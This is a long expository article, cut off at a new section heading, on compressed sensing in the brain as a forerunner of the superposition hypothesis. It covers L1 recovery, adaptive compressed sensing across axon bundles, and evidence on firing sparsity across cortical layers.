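# Compressed Sensing in the Brain as a Precursor to the Superposition Hypothesis

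## How a few neurons can carry many sparse variables

Compressed sensing is the part of signal processing that deals with recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. Mathematicians worked out its core results between about 2004 and 2006, with cameras and medical scanners among the intended uses. Within a few years, theoretical neuroscientists were using it to study how much information a small number of cells can carry when a large number of signals must pass through them. Brains have many such bottlenecks. A cortical area sends its output through far fewer long-range fibres than it has neurons, and the nose is exposed to many more odorants than it has types of receptor.

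This work led to the claim that M neurons can carry the values of N variables, with N well above M, as long as only a few of those variables (K of them) are nonzero at any one moment. Recovering the values takes a nonlinear procedure, because no fixed set of weighted sums of the M neurons' activities gives all N values back exactly.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks make a closely similar claim, the superposition hypothesis, which they developed in 2020 and demonstrated in a toy model in 2022. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) applies compressed sensing directly to it. The standard neuroscience survey is *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis* (Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2012). They start from the "curse of dimensionality", the way problems become much harder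 to solve as the number of variables grows. They argue that signals with some hidden simplicity escape the curse in specific situations. The kind of simplicity that matters most here is sparsity, which means that most values are zero.

The variables form a list s of N numbers, such as the concentrations of N odorants or the firing rates of N neurons one stage upstream. Each of the M neurons takes a weighted sum of them, so neuron i has activity x_i = A_i1·s_1 + … + A_iN·s_N, or x = As in matrix form. The weights make up the measurement matrix A, which has one row per neuron and one column per variable. Column j is the pattern of activity across the M neurons when only variable j is on, and it can be pictured as a direction in a space with M axes.

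Recovering s from x means solving M equations in N unknowns. When M is smaller than N, there are nonzero lists u for which Au = 0, and adding any such u to s leaves every neuron's activity unchanged. So infinitely many lists fit the same activity. They form a flat space of N − M dimensions, and x alone can't identify which of them is s.

Sparsity resolves this ambiguity. Suppose two different lists, each with K nonzero values, produced the same activity. Their difference would have at most 2K nonzero values and would produce no activity. If the weights in A are random, no such difference exists once M is large enough. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives 2K + 1 as a sufficient value of M, regardless of N.

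The one list that fits is hard to find. The obvious method is to try every possible set of K active positions until one can reproduce x. Krzakala, Mezard and colleagues (2012) explain that only one set gives consistent equations and that this method needs fewer measurements than any practical alternative they compare it with, but that it is infeasible for large signals. With 40 of 200 variables active, there are about 10^42 sets to try.

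The practical substitute is L1 minimization, which chooses, from all the lists that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, explain why this sum is used. Minimizing the number of nonzero entries directly is a hard combinatorial problem. The count can be replaced by the sum of |s_i|^p for some power p, but for p below 1 the problem still has local minima in which a search can get stuck. At p = 1 it becomes convex, and a standard linear program can solve it. Candès and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, proved that this program recovers sparse signals to very high accuracy from a small number of random measurements, and that in a certain sense no other scheme with the same number of measurements can do better.

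Setting p = 2 gives least squares, which here means choosing the fitting list with the smallest sum of squares. This is even easier to compute, but it fails badly. Squaring penalizes one large value more than several small ones with the same total (a single 1 adds 1 to the sum, while two halves add only a half), so the method spreads the answer over all the variables. *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Wakin, 2008) compares the two methods on a sparse signal several hundred entries long, using 60 of its Fourier coefficients. L1 minimization recovers the signal exactly, while the least-squares answer is not even a reasonable approximation.

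### Three variables on two neurons

The smallest interesting case has three variables and two neurons (N = 3, M = 2). The variables can be assigned directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two neurons' activities: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions add up to zero, so raising all three variables by the same amount t is a change that leaves both neurons' activities the same, and it is the only such change.

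The signal (1, 0, 0) produces the activity (1, 0), as does every list of the form (1 + t, t, t). The sum of absolute values, |1 + t| + 2|t|, is smallest at t = 0, so L1 minimization recovers the signal exactly. The sum of squares, (1 + t)² + 2t², is smallest at t = −1/3, so least squares returns (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which makes the first variable too weak and the two inactive variables active.

If two variables are active instead, as in (1, 1, 0), the lists that fit the neurons' activity are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). The sum of absolute values falls from 2 at t = 0 to its minimum of 1 at t = −1, so L1 minimization returns (0, 0, −1), which is wrong in every position. The procedure is not at fault, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce identical activity in both neurons and the second is sparser.

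But if the variables cannot be negative, (0, 0, −1) is ruled out. Then t must be at least 0, so the sum is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, the true signal.

Adding the same amount to all three variables leaves the two neurons' activity unchanged, so each decoding method returns the true values minus some common amount. Least squares subtracts their mean, L1 minimization subtracts their median, and L1 minimization with a nonnegativity constraint subtracts their minimum. Recovery is exact when the subtracted amount is zero. The median is zero when only one variable is active, or when two are active with opposite signs, but not when two share a sign. The minimum of three nonnegative values is zero as long as at least one variable is silent. The same two neurons can therefore carry any one active variable if signs are free, and any two if all values are nonnegative. When all three variables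 are active at equal strength, the neurons show no activity, so no decoder can distinguish this case from all three being silent.

How many variables a set of neurons can carry thus depends on how many are active at once and on what else we can assume about them. Assuming they are nonnegative is natural in biology, where firing rates and odorant concentrations cannot drop below zero. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler et al., 2019) reviews evidence that a wide range of neuronal responses fits a sparse code with nonnegative values.

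The advantage persists in large systems. Donoho and Tanner calculated how many active variables L1 minimization can handle when there are half as many random measurements as variables. K can reach 0.3848 of M if values can be positive or negative, and 0.5581 of M if they are nonnegative. With 200 variables and 100 neurons, that is about 38 and 55 active variables, respectively. These limits apply to a typical pattern of active variables. If recovery must succeed for every pattern, the fractions drop to 0.0894 and 0.1335, or about 8 and 13 active variables. The higher limits apply when the wiring is random with respect to the signals, even if the signals themselves are orderly. The lower limits also cover cases where the signals happen to have the patterns that are hardest to recover with that wiring.

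Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010), in *Statistical mechanics of compressed sensing*, found a further threshold for nonnegative signals. Past it, only one nonnegative signal fits the measurements, so any method that finds a nonnegative fit recovers the signal, with no optimization needed. Two neurons are too few for that here, since (2, 2, 1) is also nonnegative and produces the same responses as (1, 1, 0).

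### Which weights work, and how many neurons

The measurement matrix must make each neuron respond to a mixture of many variables, so that whichever few variables are active, they affect most of the measurements. If each neuron instead copied a different variable, M neurons would record M variables perfectly but carry no information about the other N − M.

This property is called incoherence, meaning that no measurement resembles any single element of the basis in which the signal is sparse. Candès and Wakin measure the opposite, coherence, as √N times the largest overlap between any measurement and any basis element (both scaled to length 1). It ranges from 1, the best case, to √N, the worst. Candès and Romberg (2006), in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, showed that if the M measurements are chosen at random from a full set of N orthogonal ones, L1 minimization is almost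 certain to succeed once M exceeds a constant times μ²·K·log N, where μ is the coherence. In the worst case μ² equals N and the result gives no useful guarantee, while in the best case M has to grow only with K and the logarithm of N.

Random weights come close to the best case. A randomly chosen set of orthogonal directions has a coherence of about √(2 log N) with any fixed basis, whatever that basis is. This is the property that made the theory attractive to people who think about brains. A random projection, meaning a measurement matrix with weights drawn at random, needs no information about the signals it will carry, so development could in principle lay down the wiring first and leave the question of what is sparse for later. (Random projections also roughly preserve the distances between signals, a fact that goes back to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.)

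The usual bound for random weights is that M must be of order K log(N/K). *Emergent phases of superposition* cites this as an estimate of capacity in artificial networks too.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that when K of N variables are active, L1 recovery fails sharply if the number of measurements, M, falls below a threshold that scales as K log(N/K). Specifying which K variables are active takes roughly K log(N/K) units of information, so if each measurement supplies a limited amount, M has to grow in proportion.

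Donoho and Tanner found that when the number of variables N is much larger than the number of active ones K, L1 minimization needs about 2K ln(N/M) neurons, where M is the number of neurons itself. For 10,000 variables with 100 active, that comes to about 570 neurons. Doubling the number of variables to 20,000 while keeping 100 active raises the requirement only to about 680, while doubling the number of active ones to 200 among the original 10,000 raises it to about 940.

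The earlier figure of 2K + 1 has no logarithm because it assumes noiseless real-valued measurements, which can hold unlimited information, and an exhaustive search that can use all of it. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk, Price and colleagues, 2011) studies the more realistic case where recovery must be stable, meaning that a signal that is only approximately sparse is recovered with an error proportional to its departure from sparsity. Stable recovery requires at least on the order of K log(N/K) linear measurements. Neurons are noisy and their signals are never exactly sparse, so this bound is the relevant one for them.

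### The boundary between recovery and failure

Suppose 40 of N = 200 variables are active, so that f = K/N = 0.2, and we take M = 120 random measurements, or three per active variable. By Donoho and Tanner's figures, L1 minimization should recover this signal, because 100 measurements would be enough for about 38 active variables and 40 need only slightly more. Candès and Wakin report a slightly more cautious practical rule of four measurements per nonzero value, and recover an image with 25,000 nonzero coefficients from 96,000 measurements.

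In a plot of M/N against f, a single curve separates success from failure. Advani and colleagues tested this curve by simulation with N = 500, solving 50 random problems at each point of a fine grid. Apart from a narrow strip along the curve, L1 minimization succeeded in all 50 runs above the curve and in none below. The strip narrows as N grows, so the boundary becomes sharp in the limit. Its position depends only on how many values are active, not on how large they are or how they are distributed.

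For small f, the review literature gives the height of the curve as f log(1/f). This is only a scaling law, so plugging numbers into it can give wrong answers. It omits the factor of 2 in Donoho and Tanner's result, and at f = 0.2 it gives 64 measurements for 200 variables, when the true requirement is a little over 100.

Just below the boundary, recovery is no longer perfect, but the average error rises smoothly from zero, and it rises more gently if many of the active values are small. Advani and colleagues could predict the errors further below the boundary in detail. Each recovered value behaves like the true value plus Gaussian noise, after a step called soft thresholding, which sets values smaller in magnitude than some threshold to zero and shrinks the rest toward zero by the amount of the threshold. One of their cases had 500 variables, 100 of them active with values of +1 or −1,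 and only 100 measurements. The noise had a variance of 1.06 and the threshold was 1.43. With those figures, about two thirds of the active variables come back as zero and about one in six silent variables comes back as active, so the code is close to useless with only one neuron per active variable.

### Reading the code with neurons

The same paper describes an iterative recovery scheme that two layers of neurons might carry out, which makes it a more plausible model of a brain than a linear program run on a computer. One layer, of M neurons, holds the residual r, the part of the input x that the current estimate fails to explain. The other, of N neurons, holds the estimate s. At each step, the second layer adds Aᵀr (the residual sent back through the weights) to its estimate and applies a soft threshold, and the first layer computes x − As plus a fraction of its own previous residual.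 If the process settles, it settles on an L1 solution. The reconstruction is much worse without the fraction of the previous residual.

The reading layer in this scheme has N neurons, as many as there are variables, so compression saves cells or fibres only at the narrow stage. The connections between the layers also have to match A, but a brain area that receives compressed signals doesn't have access to the weights that compressed them. It would have to find equivalent weights from the signals alone.

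Dictionary learning, or sparse coding, is the name for that problem. Given many examples x_1, …, x_P of the activity, one looks for a matrix D with N columns, the dictionary, and a sparse list s_p for each example, so as to minimize

Σ_p ( ‖x_p − D·s_p‖² + λ·‖s_p‖₁ ),

where the first term is the squared error in reproducing the example, the second is the sum of absolute values in its list, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The columns of D must have a fixed length. Otherwise one could make the second term as small as one liked by inflating D and shrinking every s_p to match. With D held fixed, finding the lists is L1 minimization again, in a form that tolerates some error. With the lists held fixed, finding D is ordinary least squares. Most methods alternate between the two. The joint problem is not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a poor solution, and even a perfect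 one leaves the order and the signs of the columns open, since swapping two columns along with their values changes nothing in the fit.

A code can be distributed without being compressed. A local code gives each variable its own neuron, so it needs as many neurons as variables, but any number of variables can be active together without interfering with one another. In a distributed code, each variable affects many neurons and each neuron responds to many variables. For example, two neurons can carry two variables as (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2. Both neurons respond to both variables, but the variables' directions are still at right angles, so applying the same sum and difference again recovers the variables perfectly. This code is a rotated local code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about artificial networks and calls for separate tests of the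 geometry and of the recovery. Compression begins when the number of variables, N, exceeds the number of neurons, M, because a space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles, and some of the N directions must overlap. An experimenter who finds neurons with mixed responses has therefore found a distributed code, but must still show that it carries more variables than neurons to establish that it is compressed.

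Ganguli and Sompolinsky apply this mathematics to neuroscience in two ways, which we can call compressed sensing of the brain and compressed sensing by the brain. The first is a laboratory method for finding which of N neurons connect to a particular cell, and how strongly. Stimulating the neurons one at a time takes N trials. But most of the possible connections are absent, so the list of connection strengths is sparse. The experimenter can therefore stimulate random groups of neurons, record the cell's response to each group, and recover the whole list by L1 minimization from far fewer trials. In this method, the experimenter chooses and records A, and a computer does the decoding. In compressed sensing by the brain, A is set by anatomy, the signals are whatever the animal encounters, and any decoding is done by other neurons, which have to learn what they need from the compressed activity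 itself.

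## Nerve-fibre bundles: sending sparse activity between brain areas

*Adaptive Compressed Sensing* (Coulter, Hillar and colleagues, 2009) and *Deciphering subsampled data* (Isely, Hillar and Sommer, 2010), two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, describe how an area of the brain might learn to read compressed input. Both treat the brain as areas joined by bundles of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output over long distances.

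Isely and colleagues do not specify the two brain areas, and begin with the constraints on any theory of how they connect. The bundle often has far fewer axons than the sending area has neurons, so it has to carry signals in compressed form. Genes are unlikely to specify the wiring point by point. Chemical gradients guide growing axons to roughly the right place, and learning has to determine which contacts matter. The two areas can also differ in size, so the receiving area cannot in general copy the sender's code neuron for neuron. As a result, the receiving area has no record of how the axons sampled the sender's activity, or of what that activity represented.

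Each axon carries the output of only one neuron, so the mixing that compressed sensing depends on must happen inside the sending area. There, each neuron with a long axon must add up the activity of many local neurons, so that only the sums travel. Coulter and colleagues therefore picture the cortex as repeatedly compressing and expanding activity. Each area expands its input into a sparse code, computes with that code locally, and sends a compressed version to other areas.

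### How narrow the bundles are

The corticospinal tract, also called the pyramidal tract, carries movement commands from the brain to the spinal cord. According to *Linking cortex and contraction*, a review of models of this pathway, it contains about one million myelinated axons. The motor cortex supplies 30% to 50% of them, but only about 0.05% of its cells, or one in 2,000, contribute to the tract. In *Axon diameters and conduction velocities in the macaque pyramidal tract*, Firmin, Field and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to sample 4,172 of the tract's axons from two monkeys. They note that thin axons far outnumber thick ones, and that the function of the thin ones remains poorly understood because they are so difficult to identify in physiological work.

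A second pathway runs from the cortex into the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that help select actions. The cortex projects to the striatum, which projects to a few small output nuclei, and these project to the thalamus and brainstem. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* gives figures of about 2.8 million neurons in the striatum and 30,000 in the output nuclei for one hemisphere of a rat's brain, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. For the mouse, it estimates about 16 striatal neurons for each neuron of the main output nucleus, assuming that half the striatum's projection neurons send axons there.

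Other reviews give higher convergence ratios. *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* reports that the number of neurons falls about tenfold from cortex to striatum and another 100- to 1,000-fold at the next stage, with an overall convergence of about 10,000 to 1. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* gives 10 to 1 and then 1,000 to 1 for the rat, but the second ratio is ten times what the neuron counts support.

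Anatomists also disagree about how widely each striatal neuron samples the cortex. *Sparse innervation and local heterogeneity in the vibrissal corticostriatal projection* notes that several thousand cortical neurons could contact each striatal projection neuron if synapses formed indiscriminately, but selective wiring would reduce that number. *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* cites estimates that each striatal neuron receives input from at most 0.01% of the cortical neurons that project to the striatum, and that neighbouring striatal neurons probably share no cortical inputs. If so, a measurement matrix for this pathway would consist almost entirely of zeros.

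None of these ratios shows that a pathway does compressed sensing, because a bundle can also be narrow when its target needs less information. The spinal cord has no obvious need to recover which neurons in the motor cortex were active in order to move muscles. The basal ganglia may discard most of what the cortex sends and keep what bears on the next action. The theory applies where the receiving area builds a large sparse code again, so bundles between cortical areas are more natural candidates. For evidence on these bundles, both Berkeley papers rely on a tracer study of the mouse cortex by Schüz and colleagues. Coulter and colleagues interpret it as showing that the fibres reaching a target area can number only a fraction of the neurons in the area they come from.

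### Learning from compressed signals alone

Let x be the sending area's activity before compression, a list of N values. Isely and colleagues assume that x is a sparse combination of fixed patterns, x = Ψs. The columns of Ψ are the patterns, which the statistics of the signals determine, and only K entries of s are nonzero. The bundle compresses the N values of x into M values, y = Φx, where the anatomy determines Φ. The measurement matrix A of the earlier notation is therefore ΦΨ.

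Ordinary compressed sensing recovers s from y by L1 minimization, given Φ and Ψ. Ordinary dictionary learning finds Ψ from many examples of x. The receiving area has no access to Φ, Ψ or x. Isely and colleagues propose that it run dictionary learning on y, treating the compressed signals as if they were raw data. They call the method adaptive compressive sampling, and Coulter and colleagues call it adaptive compressed sensing.

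The receiving area minimizes the same objective given earlier for dictionary learning, with λ again weighing sparsity against accuracy. It searches for a dictionary D and, for each input y, a sparse list ŝ. D starts out random, and the area alternates between finding the lists and adjusting D until D stops changing. D has one column for each neuron in the receiving area, and this number need not match anything in the sender.

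Each column of D is a pattern across the M fibres. It looks like noise because the random wiring has scrambled it, and the procedure doesn't identify the corresponding pattern in the original signal. Gleichman and Eldar had earlier posed the problem of finding these original patterns, Ψ, from Φ and many examples of y, which they called blind compressed sensing. In general, this problem has no unique solution. Dictionary learning can at best recover the product ΦΨ, and because Φ has more columns than rows, many different choices of Ψ give the same product.

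Isely and colleagues get around this by asking for less. They want the sparse lists and not the original signals, on the grounds that one brain area can make use of another's message without being able to redraw it. If a certain neuron in the receiving area becomes active whenever a certain pattern is present at the source, later stages can learn what to do about that pattern from its consequences. (Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activations as sparse combinations of learned directions, also have to find the directions from the activity alone.)

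A separate procedure is needed to find out whether the lists are right. It resembles the way physiologists measure a receptive field, the pattern of stimulation that a neuron responds to. After learning has finished, the experimenter presents known, uncompressed signals x, notes the list ŝ that each produces, and computes the matrix R that best reconstructs x from ŝ:

R = ⟨x·ŝᵀ⟩ ⟨ŝ·ŝᵀ⟩⁻¹,

where the angle brackets mean averages over the signals. This is ordinary least-squares regression. Column j of R is the pattern in the original signal that receiving neuron j stands for. If R·ŝ reproduces signals that the experimenter held back, the lists represent the originals and not just their compressed versions. The receiving area never uses R, and the uncompressed signals play no part in the learning.

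### The two theorems and their conditions

Isely and colleagues state two theorems about this matrix. The first assumes that a random projection compresses the signals, that learning converges to a dictionary D that yields sparse lists, and that ⟨ŝ·ŝᵀ⟩ is invertible. Under these assumptions, D = ΦR, so each learned pattern is the compressed image of the corresponding pattern in R.

When the lists reproduce the compressed signals exactly, so that y = Dŝ, the proof takes one line:

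ΦR = ⟨Φx·ŝᵀ⟩⟨ŝ·ŝᵀ⟩⁻¹ = ⟨y·ŝᵀ⟩⟨ŝ·ŝᵀ⟩⁻¹ = D⟨ŝ·ŝᵀ⟩⟨ŝ·ŝᵀ⟩⁻¹ = D.

This line does not depend on Φ being random. It also does not determine whether the patterns in R are related to the ones that generated the signals, since many matrices R satisfy ΦR = D.

The second theorem closes that gap for signals that have a sparse representation in some dictionary Ψ, again assuming that learning settles on a dictionary that yields sparse lists. The lists are then a sparse representation of the original signals, with R as their dictionary, and every column of Ψ appears among the columns of R, possibly in a different order and multiplied by a constant. This result depends on the compression, because a poorly chosen Φ could make two different sparse signals look alike on the fibres. The receiving area might then learn a dictionary that fits y well but mixes up the sources.

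Isely and colleagues say only that both theorems hold "under mild hypotheses", and they leave the details to later work. Hillar and Sommer published conditions for unique recovery from subsampled data in 2015. Both theorems also assume that dictionary learning converges, which is a harder condition to meet because learning can get stuck at a poor solution. The theorems don't establish how often this happens, so one has to run the algorithm to find out.

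### What the simulations recovered

Isely and colleagues used image patches of 16 by 16 pixels (N = 256) and compressed each one to M = 128 measurements using a random matrix with Gaussian weights. In their first experiments, they made each patch by adding up K = 8 patterns chosen at random from a known set. One set contained single pixels, another the cosine waves used in image compression (the discrete cosine transform, or DCT), and a third small oriented stripes that dictionary learning had extracted from photographs. They trained a separate network on each kind of patch, estimated R from 10,000 uncompressed patches, and tested the reconstructions on 1,000 more.

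In all three cases R closely resembled a reordering of the true patterns, as expected from the second theorem. The mean signal-to-noise ratio was 34 decibels for single pixels, 36 for the stripes and 47 for the cosine waves. At 34 decibels the squared error is about 1/2,500 of the squared signal, and at 47 it is about 1/50,000. With the cosine waves, 95.4% of the lists had exactly the right eight entries active, and setting very small entries to zero raised this to 100%.

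The experiments tested easy conditions, with only eight active variables. By Donoho and Tanner's limits, L1 minimization can recover about 49 active variables from 128 random measurements of 256 values when the dictionary is known. The results therefore show that the receiving area can learn the dictionary when the bundle has plenty of spare capacity, but they provide little evidence of how close to the limit such learning can get. Isely and colleagues mention successful runs with tenfold compression, but give detailed results on synthetic data only for twofold compression.

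On noiseless patches, the adaptive method was much less accurate than ordinary compressed sensing because it had to estimate both D and R from examples. Ordinary compressed sensing, given the true dictionary, reached 308 decibels, which is as exact as the computer's arithmetic allows. When the experimenters added noise to the patches, the two methods gave nearly identical results over a wide range of noise levels, and knowing the dictionary helped again only when the noise was very strong. The comparison with noise matters more for a brain, where noise is always present.

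Natural images are only approximately sparse, so neither method can recover them exactly. Isely and colleagues compared the adaptive method with two versions of ordinary compressed sensing, one using the cosine patterns and the other using a dictionary they had learned from uncompressed photographs. The adaptive method did much better than the first and slightly better than the second. The second ranking may depend on how they set λ, however, and they think the two methods most likely perform about equally well. That would still be a good result, because the adaptive method learns without uncompressed images.

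Reconstruction improved when the receiving area had more neurons than the image had pixels, and got worse when it had fewer. In a chain of three areas, each compressing its sparse code again before passing it on, the neurons at every stage still responded to oriented stripes. Isely and colleagues admit that resending the same message is a "vacuous model of neural computation", and they used the chain only to test whether the signal degrades.

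Coulter and colleagues had earlier tried a tighter bottleneck, passing 144 pixels through 60 measurements to a network of 432 neurons. On average, the network reconstructed image patches as well as ordinary compressed sensing did, and the quality varied less from patch to patch. The reconstructions were worse than those of conventional sparse coding, which has access to all 144 pixels. When the 432 neurons sent their activity through another bottleneck of 60 measurements, about one for every seven neurons, a second network of the same size formed a usable code from it.

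A receiving area that worked this way would adapt to whatever input it received. Isely and colleagues connect this with a 1988 report by Sur, Garraghty and Roe, who redirected axons from the retina of newborn animals to the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound. Cells in that part of the thalamus and in the auditory cortex came to respond to light, with properties typical of visual cortex. Adaptive compressed sensing can explain this result, but so can any learning rule that adjusts to the statistics of its input.

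### A circuit that finds the sparse list

Isely and colleagues computed the sparse lists with a standard optimization routine, and their simulations leave open how neurons could do the same. Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen had described a suitable circuit in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* (2008), which they named the locally competitive algorithm. Each neuron i in the receiving area has an internal state u_i, comparable to a membrane voltage, and an output ŝ_i. The state changes according to

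τ · du_i/dt = d_i·y − u_i − Σ_{j≠i} (d_i·d_j)·ŝ_j,

where d_i is column i of the dictionary and τ sets the speed. The first term is the feedforward drive, which measures how well the input matches the neuron's own pattern. The second is a leak that pulls the state back toward zero. The third is inhibition from every other active neuron, in proportion to its output and to the overlap between the two patterns. The output ŝ_i is u_i after soft thresholding, with a threshold of θ.

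Suppose two neurons have patterns with an overlap of 0.8, the input matches the first pattern exactly, and the threshold θ is 0.1. The drives are 1 and 0.8, so both neurons would fire under a simple threshold. In the circuit, the first neuron settles at an output of 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second neuron's state is then 0.08, which is below the threshold, so it stops firing.

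Once the network has settled, the unexplained part of the input, y − Dŝ, overlaps with the pattern of each active neuron by exactly θ in magnitude, and with the pattern of each silent neuron by no more than θ. These are the conditions for the list ŝ to minimize the dictionary-learning cost for a fixed D, with λ = 2θ. So a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another can carry out the L1 step. It needs only one layer of N neurons, whereas the two-layer scheme of Advani and colleagues uses a separate population to compute the unexplained part.

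The circuit still needs a connection of the right strength between any two neurons with overlapping patterns, and a network of 432 neurons has about 93,000 pairs. Where two patterns overlap negatively, the connection has to excite instead of inhibit. The circuit's neurons also exchange continuous values, while most real neurons communicate in spikes.

These lateral connections affect the receptive fields a physiologist would measure. Coulter and colleagues proved that in a conventional sparse coding network, which receives uncompressed input, a neuron's receptive field has the same shape as its feedforward weights. With a random compressing projection, the two almost surely differ. In their simulations the feedforward weights looked blurred and noisy, but competition among the neurons produced smooth receptive fields that resembled those in the visual cortex. Conventional models need feedforward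 wiring that matches the receptive field exactly. Coulter and colleagues acknowledge that the wiring from thalamus to visual cortex is somewhat specific, but they find no experimental support for an exact match, and their model doesn't require one.

### When each fibre can sample only its neighbourhood

The Berkeley simulations used dense random matrices, in which every fibre draws on every value in the sending area. In the optic nerve, this would require each output cell of the retina to receive input from every photoreceptor, but real output cells receive input only from those in a small patch. In *Learning sparse codes from compressed representations with biologically plausible local wiring constraints* (2020), Fallah, Willats and colleagues asked whether the learning still works if each fibre can sample only nearby values.

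Fallah and colleagues tested two kinds of matrix, both mostly zeros with random weights elsewhere. The parameter L is the fraction of each row that is not zero. The block-diagonal matrix divides the pixels into separate groups, each with its own set of fibres. With 256 pixels, 128 fibres and L = 1/16, there are 16 groups, each with 8 fibres carrying 16 pixels. In the banded matrix, each fibre samples 16 consecutive pixels, and the window shifts by about two pixels from one fibre to the next, so neighbouring fibres overlap in what they sample, as neighbouring cells in the retina do. They numbered the pixels along a curve that winds through the whole patch, so that consecutive pixels are also close together in the image.

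They proved that, for both kinds of matrix, the sparse lists learned from compressed data are with high probability equivalent to those for the uncompressed data, up to order and scale, if M is at least a constant times K·log²K·log²N. This is somewhat more than dense matrices need. The proof assumes that the patterns are Fourier waves, which extend over the whole image. The choice of patterns matters more here than with dense wiring. If the active patterns were single pixels that all fell within one block, 8 fibres would have to carry the entire signal while the other 120 carried nothing.

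The theorem also assumes (K + 1) times as many examples as there are ways to choose K active patterns out of N. For K = 8 and N = 256, that is nearly 4 × 10^15 examples, far more than any animal could see. The theorem describes the ideal solution and does not guarantee that a practical algorithm will reach it. As with Isely and colleagues, the practical evidence comes from simulation.

Fallah and colleagues trained their models on 80,000 patches from eight photographs, again with twofold compression, and tested them on 20,000 patches from two others. Local wiring hardly changed the coding error, even when each fibre sampled only 1/16 of the patch. They also compared the learned receptive fields with measurements from the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys. All the models, including the one without compression, produced receptive fields with roughly the right range of shapes, but these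 were generally smaller than the real ones. The real receptive fields were more symmetrical than those from every model except the banded one.

This removes the objection that the theory needs impossible wiring, at least for twofold compression, but it doesn't show that visual cortex learns from randomly compressed input. Sparse coding of complete images gives much the same receptive fields, so apart from the modest difference in symmetry, a match with the monkey data can't distinguish the two accounts.

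### Do the sending neurons fire more densely?

Mixing turns a sparse code into a dense one, an effect that experimenters can look for. If 8 of 256 neurons are active and each fibre carries a random weighted sum over all 256, then every fibre carries a signal. Isely and colleagues therefore predicted that neurons with local connections, which they place in the upper layers of the cortex, fire more sparsely than neurons that send axons to distant areas. Researchers usually compare layers 2 and 3, near the surface, with layer 5, which sends output to targets outside the cortex.

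Recordings from the sensory cortex of mice mostly show this difference. *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication* reviews several of them. In the area that processes touch by the whiskers, O'Connor and colleagues found that 10% of the neurons produced about half of all the spikes, while another 50% together produced less than 3%. Silent neurons were most common in layers 2 and 3. In the visual cortex, excitatory neurons in layers 2 to 4 fired spontaneously at a much lower rate than those in layers 5 and 6. In the auditory cortex, too, activity in layers 2 and 3 was much sparser. *Mouse V1 population correlates of visual detection rely on heterogeneity* summarizes earlier work that found sparse responses and low peak rates in layers 2 and 3 and denser responses in layer 5.

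The cortex may also have a counterpart to the step from a dense input to a sparse code. Layer 4 is the main input layer for signals from the thalamus. *Transformation of primary sensory cortical representations from layer 4 to layer 2* reports that touching an object with the whiskers activates a large population of layer 4 neurons, each of which responds with low probability. The response in layer 2 is sparser and more consistent, and the top 1% of responding neurons produce more than a third of it. An observer can also identify the whisker and the force of the touch more accurately from layer 2 activity. This is roughly what we would expect from a receiving area that expands compressed input into a sparse code.

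But the layers don't divide neatly into local and long-distance neurons. In the whisker recordings, the median firing rate was as low in layer 6, which includes neurons that project to the thalamus, as in layers 2 and 3. It was high in layer 4, whose neurons mostly connect locally. Layers 2 and 3 also send many axons to other cortical areas. *Spiking in auditory cortex following thalamic stimulation is dominated by cortical network* attributes direct communication between cortical areas to these layers, and fast output to motor centres to the deep layers. If that is right, the sparsest neurons are among those that send signals through the bundles the theory was meant to explain, which is the opposite of what it predicts. A cleaner test would compare neurons within a single layer whose axons leave the area with those whose axons stay in it.

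There are other explanations for the sparse firing. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* describes a model that learns to predict its next input and produces the same order of sparseness as the recordings (layers 2 and 3, then 4, then 5). *Translaminar recurrence from layer 5 suppresses superficial cortical layers* reports that activity in layer 5 suppresses firing in layers 2 and 3, which could make the upper layers quiet regardless of the code they use. The difference in sparseness between layers also may not hold at every moment. In the auditory cortex study, layers 2 and 3 joined bursts of network activity less reliably than layer 5, but fired just as densely during the largest bursts.

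In the entorhinal cortex, which links the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex, the order is reversed. *Deep layer neurons in the rat medial entorhinal cortex fire sparsely* reports a median rate of 2.4 spikes per second for 33 neurons in the superficial layers and 0.0 for 37 neurons in the deep layers, about half of which were silent. This is a clear exception to a rule about layers, but a less clear one to a rule about long axons. The deep layers have distant targets, but so do the superficial layers, which supply the hippocampus with its main cortical input.

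The hippocampus may be a better case, because its area CA1 passes sparse activity to the subiculum, which sends axons to many other parts of the brain. Each CA1 neuron fires when a rat is in a particular place, so few are active at any moment. Kim, Ganguli and Frank recorded from both regions (*Spatial Information Outflow from the Hippocampal Circuit*, 2012) and found that the code for space became denser with distance from CA1. Neurons in the far part of the subiculum fired at higher rates and over more of the rat's surroundings, and on average a subicular neuron carried more information about the rat's location than a CA1 neuron. Kim and colleagues suggested that the subiculum compresses the sparse hippocampal code into a form suited to long-distance transmission.

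Compression would produce denser firing and more information per neuron, but we would expect the same from neurons that simply fire more and respond to several places each. Neither measurement shows that the subiculum's output preserves the activity of individual CA1 cells. The recordings also do not cover the areas at the other end of the axons, where Isely and colleagues' theory requires neurons to turn the dense signal back into a sparse code.

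## Short-term memory: holding a sequence longer than the number of neurons

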